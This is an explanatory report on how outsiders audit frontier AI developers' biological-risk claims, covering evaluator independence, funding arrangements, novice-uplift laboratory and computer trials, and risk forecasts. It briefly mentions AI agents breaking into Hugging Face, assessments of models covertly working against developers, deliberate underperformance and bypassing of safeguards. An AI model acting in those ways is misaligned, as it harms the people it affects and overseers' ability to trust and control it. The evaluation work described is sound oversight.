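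Suppose a developer tested an unusually capable version of its model and deleted the results. An auditor at AAL-1 could rerun the virology tests on the version it received without suspecting that anything was missing. At AAL-2, a staff interview or a gap in the computing records might reveal the missing test. But nobody can yet reliably prove that no such test took place, so even a good audit today depends partly on the company's honesty.

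Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to list its assumptions and to expire when any of them stops being true. For instance, a finding that a model can't help with a particular biological design task might assume that the model has no access to specialised software. The finding would expire if the developer gave the model that software.

### Taking one claim apart

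Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer of Heron 2, claims that its next model, Heron 3, does not cross the company's upper biological threshold. Like CB-2, that threshold concerns well-funded teams. The claim depends on at least five premises.

| Premise | How it could be wrong | How outsiders could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield has considered the attackers who matter | It planned for amateurs and overlooked trained scientists | Review the method before testing begins |
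| The tests measure what holds those attackers back | The questions cover published facts, but the team lacks scientific judgement | Have biologists review the method, and compare the tests with real laboratory work |
| Larkfield drew out the model's full ability | Heron 3 refused questions or had too little computing time | Run new tests on a helpful-only version |
| The results support the conclusion | Larkfield dismissed one high score without a good reason | Review the risk report with the private results |
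| Larkfield tested the model it released and disclosed every relevant result | Staff changed Heron 3 after the last test | Audit the company's records |

A pre-release evaluator mostly tests whether Larkfield drew out the model's full ability. STREAM, the checklist for model reports, would help readers see what Larkfield disclosed about the other premises, but not whether those disclosures were true. If Larkfield licensed its tests from SecureBio, a different group of biologists should judge whether the tests measure the danger.

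Checking one premise isn't enough. If each of the five premises is 95% likely to be true, and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. An excellent outside test might raise confidence in one premise to 99%, but that would raise the overall figure only to about 81%. In practice the premises are probably linked, because the same staff often choose both the threat model and the tests. If each premise is still 95% likely, the chance that all five are true could then be anywhere from 75% to 95%.

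This is the chance that Larkfield's argument is sound. The chance that Heron 3 is safe could be higher, since the model might fall below the threshold for reasons Larkfield never considered. METR took this position on Claude Opus 4.6.

### When a reviewer disagrees

None of these reviewers could stop a release. They could only try to persuade OpenAI, whose leadership had the final decision on gpt-oss. But unlike later critics, they saw the method while OpenAI could still run new tests. This timing is especially important for an open-weight model, because even a convincing objection would come too late a week after release.

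Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about the models. They then send the approved Risk Report to the board and the trust. External reviewers receive it within a week of that, when customers are already using the released models it covers. Anthropic says it will try to move towards completing the external review before the board and the trust consider the report, and that it may eventually require this.

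The board and the trust must approve a Risk Report if the decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the same danger. This gives them a veto in those cases, but an outside reviewer would still have to convince them to use it.

The policy also doesn't require Anthropic to answer a reviewer's objections or change its decision. Anthropic did respond to METR's criticism of the research automation section with planned changes to the text. METR published one review of the original version and another that anticipated the changes, and recommended that readers use the first. Without a review of the original version, readers might not know what the reviewer had objected to once a company corrected its report. METR's review came out in May 2026, more than two months after the Risk Report, so the changes could not have affected the original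 release of Claude Opus 4.6.

Reviewers therefore influence developers mainly by publishing their findings. Brundage and colleagues propose letting companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions, and sending the full audit to the board, the executives and sometimes regulators. Embedded evaluators could raise objections earlier, and a law could require audits or give a regulator the power to act on them. Even without a law, a developer could promise to publish a reply to each serious objection before releasing a model. The developer would still make the final decision but would have to explain publicly why it was going ahead.

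## Can evaluators be independent of the companies they check?

Outside reviewers can influence a developer through publication only if they can bear the consequences of publishing unfavorable findings. A developer can influence a review in at least six ways. People often focus on payment, but an evaluator that refuses it may still face the other five.

| Question | What can go wrong if the developer controls the answer |
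|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator? | The developer picks a group that is likely to be lenient or lacks the right expertise |
| Who pays? | The evaluator softens a finding to keep the contract |
| Who sets the scope? | The evaluator does a thorough review of the wrong thing |
| Who controls the analysis? | The developer's staff explain away a worrying score |
| Who may publish? | A damaging result stays private |
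| Who decides on future access? | The evaluator holds back this year in order to get invited next year |

A company's control over one part of a review can undo the evaluators' independence in another. Suppose Larkfield, a fictional AI developer, pays a group of biologists a fixed fee whatever they find and lets them write their own conclusions. If Larkfield allows them to test only how often its model, Heron 3, refuses harmful requests, they could write an honest report that leaves out how well the model answers virology questions. Or suppose Larkfield lets ten groups test whatever they like but must approve anything they publish. If five groups find a serious problem and Larkfield blocks their reports, the public sees only the five favorable reviews, even though all ten groups were honest.

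OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from agreements that require outside testers to get the company's written approval before they publish. OpenAI says it reviews their work for confidentiality and factual accuracy. But the excerpts classify anything a tester produces with a non-public version of a model as confidential. On a plain reading, that covers results from a helpful-only model even after launch. In biology, those are often the most informative results. OpenAI evidently gives permission sometimes, since SecureBio published its findings on the helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol. One excerpt lifts most of the confidentiality after two years, but the model will probably be obsolete by then.

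### How SecureBio, METR and Canary pay for their work

SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and does other assessments for free. It refuses funding that depends on the results and doesn't let any AI developer control its work financially or organisationally. An evaluator that is only paid its costs has less to lose than one with a profitable contract, but those costs include salaries. Losing a client would be hard for an organisation that got most of its budget this way, even if no single payment depended on a result.

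SecureBio also keeps control of its analysis but doesn't always have the right to publish it. In October 2026 Anthropic set out three tiers of outside evaluation. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, places SecureBio on the lowest tier, where evaluators conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators on the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. SecureBio's own rules stop a developer from cutting unfavourable results out of a report, but this does little to protect the public if the developer can block the whole report.

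METR has gone further to avoid taking money from the companies it evaluates. It is funded mainly by donations from foundations and individuals, and refuses any made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It does accept a significant amount of free computing from developers, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. In a disclosure that NPR quoted, METR acknowledged that this help and its work with unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with such staff. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that some critics doubt METR is independent, pointing to its links with people who work at Anthropic or have invested in it. One of these critics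 is David Sacks, who used to advise the White House on AI.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, suggests that access alone can affect what an evaluator publishes. METR disclosed in the report that it had tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. According to a reader's comment on the report, METR also acknowledged in a footnote that companies could leave the process silently at any time, and that it had avoided some unflattering claims to preserve working relationships. METR stood by its conclusions and called for clearer rules about what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

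Canary, a philanthropically funded project of RAND and METR, combines METR's experience of testing autonomous AI with RAND's policy research, and its work includes biosecurity. According to RAND's *Canary*, most of the funding comes from The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, and RAND adds some of its own discretionary research funds. A developer that dislikes a result can't cut off a philanthropist's grant. But Canary still needs a developer's consent to test unreleased models, and philanthropists have their own priorities.

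### Accenture inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced a very different arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September 2026. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes employee-like access that lets the firm's evaluators observe models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and releases them, and speak directly to staff. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes testing models and safeguards, trying to make models misbehave, and assessing whether they act as people intend.

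This list doesn't single out biology. Tests of safeguards could cover the filters that block questions about weapons, but checking a filter is much easier than judging whether a model has crossed CB-2, Anthropic's upper weapons threshold. Accenture would need experienced biologists to make that judgment, however good its access was.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now, but wants pooled or government money to replace this in the long term. The deal is not exclusive, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

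Accenture also has a commercial interest in Anthropic's success. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a consulting practice built around Claude, and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture professionals to use the model. Accenture therefore earns money by helping businesses adopt a product that its staff now evaluate. A few days earlier, Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI (Constellation Research, *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale*, 2025). That partnership makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but also gives it a commercial interest in a direct competitor's success and in businesses adopting AI generally.

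When NPR asked about the conflict, Anthropic did not respond. Accenture referred NPR to the two companies' press releases, which did not address it. In its announcement, Anthropic presents Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI as an advantage, and it may well be one for some kinds of testing.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter setting minimum conditions for embedded evaluators, The Straits Times reported. Under these conditions, AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators' organisations, have "other significant commercial business" with them, or make any payment that depends on the findings. Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business. The letter doesn't forbid developers from paying for evaluations, so the funding SecureBio receives for its costs could meet the conditions.

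Financial auditing shows the risk of evaluators selling other services to the companies they check. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited. According to the paper, Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client, and Enron's collapse wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions. In 2002 the United States banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, but it left those companies paying for their own audits. Lawmakers apparently considered the consulting work a more urgent problem than the audit fee. Accenture's mix of evaluation and other business resembles Andersen's, though nobody has accused Accenture of ignoring problems.

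Anthropic seems to recognise the principle. In October it set out four requirements for embedded evaluators: expertise, independence, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. Independence means owning no stake in Anthropic and not depending on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Faculty's evaluators might hesitate to publish anything that would hurt a business group with Anthropic's name on it, even though Accenture could argue that it is too large to depend on one client.

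METR has much stronger terms at Anthropic. On 15 October the company gave six METR staff laptops, office space and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six can publish without prior approval. Anthropic can demand redactions only in a few narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions go too far. To limit leaks, even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

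Anthropic compares this arrangement to bank supervision, where regulators permanently station examiners inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank examiner works for the state, so the bank can't choose the examiner or ask them to leave, whereas METR is inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. METR mainly studies whether developers might lose control of their AI systems, so its strong publication rights don't give a biologist the same freedom to report on weapons risk.

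### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI has followed Anthropic, but on narrower terms. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and on 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations. The details below come mostly from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the terms at length.

| Assessor | Subject | Limits |
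|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence to publish what employees reveal |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such an assessment |
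| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for undesirable behaviour | Six weeks; can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI says these first four assessments focus on alignment, or whether models act as people intend, and on safeguards for models during training and internal use. None is about biology, so they do little to check the company's judgement about its High and Critical thresholds for biology.

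Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how several reasonable conditions can together seriously limit an evaluator. OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. But OpenAI can withhold information for reasons such as security or intellectual property, and it selects the staff whom Apollo may interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Apollo might therefore miss an unfavourable fact because the employee who knows about it is not on the approved list.

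Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. It also has a process for confirming what assessors learn informally.

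Employees may also be afraid to talk. Before the announcement, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that the three had inappropriately shared information during an outside safety collaboration. He warned that the firings could discourage other staff from helping assessors, but didn't judge whether they were justified. He also welcomed OpenAI's choice of credible partners and thought the work was worthwhile, but concluded that it fell short of Altman's promise.

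### Bargaining power and the shortage of experts

All these arrangements depend on the developer's consent. Companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR, and evaluators have to decide which they can accept with dignity.

A simple calculation shows why refusing payment doesn't solve this. Suppose a developer's cooperation is worth *m* to an evaluator in payments and *a* in other benefits, such as early access and free computing. If a harsh report would raise the chance of losing that cooperation by *d*, the expected cost of publishing it is:

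*d*(*m* + *a*)

An evaluator that takes no money from a company can still depend heavily on it for access, because an organisation that studies unreleased models can't do its work without them. A paid evaluator whose contract guaranteed access for several years, whatever it published, could be better protected than an unpaid one whose access the company could end at any time.

Evaluators sometimes publish unwelcome findings despite this pressure. METR strongly criticised Anthropic's argument about automated research, and SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had given it less time with GPT-6 Astra than agreed. Neither organisation appears to have lost access as a result. But outsiders can't see the criticisms evaluators decided not to publish, so these examples don't show how strong the pressure is.

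The main objection to strictly separating evaluators from companies is that too few people could do the work. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, told NPR that only a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate AI. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, said that people with enough expertise have probably crossed paths with the companies during their careers. METR has struggled to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, and its founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Barnes writes in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR has to compete directly with AI companies for staff. Presumably even fewer people can both judge a virology protocol and tell whether a model is deliberately underperforming.

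The objection is a good reason to tolerate shared careers and professional friendships, but not a consulting business with the same client, because expertise doesn't require one. Reviewers also don't each need expertise in both biology and AI. Biologists with no connection to AI companies could judge whether the model's answers would help an attacker, while specialists with a longer history in the industry ran the model. If a team member still owned shares in a former employer, the evaluator could assign them to a different company's review.

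Scarce experts usually have bargaining power. A company that needed approval from one of only a handful of qualified virologists would have to accept many of that virologist's conditions. Biological evaluators lack this advantage largely because a developer can usually release a model without them. A legal requirement for outside review would give them more leverage, though it could also delay releases until more people were trained to do the reviews.

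### Pooled money, assignment, rotation and disclosure

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that each of the top companies would pay about $10 million to $50 million, roughly what a large listed American company pays for its audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. They also want a protected channel through which assessors could report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

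The industry can afford a pooled fund. Anthropic's planned investment of $1 billion over five years averages $200 million a year, at least four times the largest contribution in Koivula and Tlaie's estimate. A fund would make it harder for a company to punish an evaluator by taking away its income. But Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, to provide the initial money, and a voluntary contributor could threaten to leave. In the formula, a pooled fund protects *m*, but it protects *a* only if companies also promise access to whichever evaluator the fund chooses.

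That promise would let a third party assign evaluators, which may matter more than pooling the money. In biology, the third party might often choose SecureBio anyway, because few other groups have comparable tests. SecureBio would still have a stronger position because the developer couldn't threaten to give the next job to someone else. Whoever made the assignments would have a great deal of power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned that a handful of entities should not control oversight. A fund could reduce this danger by publishing its selection criteria and letting several qualified groups take turns.

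Rotation addresses the familiarity that builds up over a long relationship. Koivula and Tlaie would require assessors who work with a single AI company to rotate after a set period, as Britain does for the auditors of listed companies. In biology, this would make it harder to compare models over time. SecureBio could compare GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra because it had tested all three, and a new group would need time to build its own tests and human baselines. A better version would keep the tests and replace the people who interpret them. For instance, a second group of biologists could review SecureBio's conclusions every few years without rebuilding its virology questions. Similarly, the same American law that restricted auditors' consulting work requires accounting firms to change the partner who leads an audit but allows the firm to stay.

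Disclosure is the easiest remedy and the only one that evaluators can largely adopt without a developer's help. The AEF-1 standard already covers conflicts of interest. METR has been unusually frank about its free computing and personal ties, and Accenture could publish a similar account, including how much it earns from work related to Claude. Readers would then know about these conflicts, although they still couldn't tell how much a conflict had changed a particular finding. Evaluators could also publish the scope and publication terms of each contract before testing begins, so that if a company later blocked the report, people would still know that a review had taken place.

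## What do open debate and independent studies add?

People can also examine biological risk without an agreement with a developer. The developer doesn't choose them or set their scope, and has no right to approve what they write. But they usually have to work with published reports and released models, as Epoch AI did in its critique of developers' evaluations. Some join a consultation, such as the one behind STREAM, and others enter a bug bounty, in which a developer pays outsiders who find flaws.

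| Route | What goes in | What comes out | Must the developer respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | Published reports and the writer's own reasoning | An objection or proposal, with replies from other readers | No |
| Independent study | Models, volunteers or test questions, and somebody's money | Scores, or a measured effect on people's performance | No |
| Expert forecast | Survey questions and the judgement of specialists or skilled forecasters | Estimates of how likely a disaster is | No |
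| Bug bounty | Attempts to get past a model's safeguards under the company's rules | A private report and perhaps a prize | It decides whether to pay, but need not publish the result |

Documented cases of public criticism alone changing a developer's biological evaluation are hard to find. The closest cases involve critics who already had a working relationship with the company. OpenAI added a troubleshooting test after the reviewers it had invited to examine gpt-oss asked for changes, and Anthropic planned revisions to a risk report after METR criticised its argument about automated research. Epoch AI's complaint that one of Anthropic's thresholds might be impossible to reach was just as specific, but Anthropic had no duty to answer it. Outside critics may have more influence on what other researchers study.

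### Two arguments from the forums

LessWrong and the EA Forum are public discussion sites where researchers and interested amateurs post essays and reply in the comments. One proposal debated there is for a public report card on AI and bioterrorism, on the grounds that having experts probe a model is too slow and expensive to repeat for every release and produces results that are hard to compare.

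The report card would separately score at least two things: a model's ability in biology with its safeguards disabled, and how well those safeguards block requests that have little legitimate use. It would also compare the likely harm from misuse with the benefits to medicine and agriculture. Most questions would concern harmless organisms, so a leaked test would not teach anyone to make a weapon. Because people have carried out biological attacks without AI, the card would treat a model's ability as making attacks easier rather than making them possible.

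The best reply is that a single grade can hide the danger, because a model that scores 60% might be mediocre at everything or excellent at the few things an attacker needs. Companies could also train their models to do well on the test. Keeping the questions secret would make that harder, but readers would then have to trust whoever held them. Testing on harmless organisms is also a problem, because a model might know much more or much less about dangerous ones.

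Another argument is that dangerous-capability tests need to be much harder. A model that fails a difficult biology exam is probably not very dangerous. If it passes, sceptics can reply that exam results don't show what would happen in a laboratory. The developer then commissions a harder test, which leads to the same dispute. Eventually a model may pass every available test while decision-makers still think the evidence is too weak to justify expensive action.

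People who make this argument want to work backwards from a result that would persuade a sceptic. Their ideal is a randomised trial in which non-experts try to make a harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with AI and half with only the internet. Each person might get $50,000, three months and a basic laboratory, and would have to find the instructions and buy the equipment themselves.

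Critics have replied that complete beginners are the wrong people to test. Many people have spent a month in a laboratory, and an extremist could pay one of them to teach the basic skills, so a beginner's clumsiness offers little protection. The critics would prefer several levels of test, each matched to a level of danger. Both groups in the trial could also succeed. That would be alarming news about biology, but it would give little reason to restrict AI, because the AI would have made no difference.

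Waiting for such a trial could also do harm, because a precaution can be worth taking long before the evidence would convince a sceptic. The harder test is therefore more useful for deciding on drastic steps, such as halting development, than for deciding whether to add ordinary safeguards.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI's effect on biology, ran a trial in the summer of 2025 that came fairly close to this ideal. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest and longest of its kind.

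The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. After giving everyone four hours of training in how to use language models, the researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. Participants in both groups worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

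The five tasks represented stages of building a virus from a known genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring genetic material. The researchers deliberately chose materials that didn't fit together into one process. Participants received goals without instructions and had to pick supplies from a list that included irrelevant items. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

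The main measure, which the researchers chose in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded more often (68.8% against 55.3% of the internet group) and about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%), but the researchers didn't correct for making several comparisons, so one significant result is weak evidence.

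More people in the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task must already have passed the first four. A small early lead can show up at many later steps.

The models gave useful instructions for growing cells but often supplied wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became somewhat less confident in AI's help, while the group without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

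### What four successes against five can rule out

The success rate in the AI group was 0.79 times the rate in the internet group. One more success in the AI group would have raised this ratio to 0.99, and two more would have raised it to 1.18, so a different outcome for two of the 153 people could have made AI appear to help rather than hinder. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half.

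A rough calculation shows why the result can't exclude a moderate benefit. Nine people succeeded. If the groups were equal in size and AI multiplied the chance of success by *k*, each successful person would have a *k*/(*k* + 1) chance of being in the AI group. The table gives the chance that four or fewer of the nine would be in that group.

| True effect of AI on the success rate | Chance of four or fewer successes in the AI group |
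|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 1.5 times | 27% |
| 2 times | 14% |
| 3 times | 5% |

The trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not triple beginners' success rate, but it could easily have produced a result like this if the models had raised that rate by half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and both groups did much worse. They calculated afterwards that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

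To learn more from so few successes, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. It estimated that AI access would make someone 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The main result has the same upper limit, but it comes from a separate calculation.) The model put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. It estimated a ratio of 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one, but it still makes "no effect" a poor summary of the findings.

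The trial could overestimate what a beginner would manage alone, because it supplied the laboratory and materials and tested the stages separately. It could also underestimate the danger, because models have improved since 2025 and some attackers would be better at using them than the participants were. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate.

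The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, helped to fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies helped to design and run it. But the funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main measure in advance, had an independent statistician assign the groups, and published their code. Those precautions would have made it hard for a funder to influence the result.

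### Novices at a computer

AI made a much larger difference to novices in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), in which participants worked entirely on computers. Most of the researchers worked at SecureBio or Scale AI, a data and AI evaluation company. They used eight sets of problems and gave participants up to 13 hours for the most demanding ones.

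Ten participants without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, with or without AI.

AI access raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about 3.5 times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as making novices "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. At 5% accuracy, the odds are about 0.053. Multiplying them by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of 18%. The gap between the odds ratio and the ratio of accuracies grows as the starting accuracy rises. Starting from 50%, the same odds ratio would raise accuracy to 81%, only 1.6 times as high.

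On SecureBio's virology test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts using the internet scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. The models often scored higher alone than novices did with AI, so many novices were evidently making good answers worse. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, for example, the models scored 49.2% alone, and novices using AI scored 25.3%.

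AI showed no benefit on one set of virology tasks, where people scored 53.4% with it and 58.2% without it. The result is hard to interpret because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for these tasks. They had also given everyone the most important scientific paper, which may explain why AI didn't help. If so, that would suggest much of AI's value to a novice lies in finding the right source.

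Zhang and colleagues claim too much about safeguards. They found that 89.6% of the participants with AI did not report difficulty getting past the safeguards, and concluded that safeguards barely reduce misuse. But people who didn't mention a problem may never have triggered a safeguard, because a test question can look more innocent than a real attacker's request. The study is also limited because only ten people answered the written questions, participants knew whether they had AI, and many of the questions came from SecureBio's own tests.

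### Why the two studies differ

The two studies' results probably differ mainly because the computer study required only an answer, which a novice could submit without understanding it. In the laboratory, a novice had to act on the advice, notice when something went wrong and describe the problem well enough to get help. Access to newer models can't explain the difference, because participants in both studies could use systems such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

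The main laboratory measure also required success at three separate tasks. If the tasks were independent, someone with a 40% chance at each would complete all three only 6.4% of the time. Raising each chance to 50% would roughly double that, to 12.5%, but the difference would still be hard to detect in a trial of this size. The computer study could detect smaller effects because the ten people who did the written tests each answered many questions.

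The internet was also a better alternative to AI for laboratory work than for questions that experts wrote to be hard to look up. Videos can teach someone to handle cells, but a search engine is of little use for such questions.

The participants' skills may matter too. In one of SecureBio's agentic tasks, designing DNA fragments, people who could program scored 77.8% with AI and 16.7% without it. But laboratory participants often got wrong DNA sequences from the models. The programmers may have been better at checking and correcting what the AI gave them.

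Together, the studies suggest that mid-2025 models gave novices a lot of knowledge that they could only partly use. Neither study tested trained scientists, who could do more with the same advice. The results therefore have little bearing on thresholds such as Anthropic's CB-2, which concerns well-resourced teams.

### From test results to the risk of an outbreak

These scores don't give the probability of a disaster, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, has tried to connect the two. Its paper *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Both groups estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how their estimates would change if AI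 reached certain abilities.

The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on SecureBio's troubleshooting test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 could already do so by April 2025.

The experts also thought that safeguards could remove most of the added risk. Their median risk estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Because the survey combined the two measures, a developer can't use the 0.4% estimate to show that its own safeguards would be enough.

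The institute later asked 77 people to predict the results of the Active Site trial before they knew them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the predictions with the actual results. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
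| 17 virology experts (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 30 biosecurity experts fell between the other two groups. Almost everyone expected AI to help a lot, and the virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that forecasting skill matters more than expertise in virology.

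Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their median estimate would have risen to 0.7% if a future trial had found that 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group. A fivefold gain in the laboratory would therefore only roughly double their estimate, presumably because an attacker would still face many other obstacles.

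The two surveys are hard to reconcile. The first panel's median expert thought the risk would reach 1.5% once AI matched top virologists. AI had already done so when the second panel answered, but that panel's median estimate was still 0.3%. The panels were different, and the second one also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Even so, the comparison suggests that forecasters are poor at predicting how a new AI ability will change their estimates.

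The forecasters behind the median also disagreed widely. Before the trial results came out, a quarter of the second panel put the risk at 0.005% or lower and another quarter put it at 1% or higher, a 200-fold difference. Events are unlikely to show who is right, since both groups think 2028 will almost certainly pass without such an outbreak. Forecasters can be scored on how well they predicted the trial results, but the 15 most accurate still had a median risk estimate of 0.18%, not far from everyone else's.

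*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a GovAI report, builds its estimate step by step from past cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events. It considers a scenario in which AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also gives significant help with the operational side of an attack. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, an increase the report equates to about 10,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the increase of half a percentage point gives an average of about two million deaths per epidemic.

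All these figures are highly uncertain, but breaking an estimate into steps makes it easier to dispute. For instance, a critic can challenge the number of people who would attempt an attack without rejecting the rest of the estimate. Developers could use such estimates to explain what they mean by "meaningful" help in their thresholds, although nothing requires them to.

### Two ways to measure refusals

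Outsiders can also test how released models respond to dangerous requests. Two benchmarks published in July 2026 led to quite different conclusions about many of the same models.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on SecureBio's benchmark. Of the benchmark's 542 prompts, 398 ask for information that a model should not give to the general public. The other 144 are harmless, though many concern sensitive subjects. The researchers gave each model each prompt ten times, and three other AI models usually decided by majority vote whether a response contained what the user asked for.

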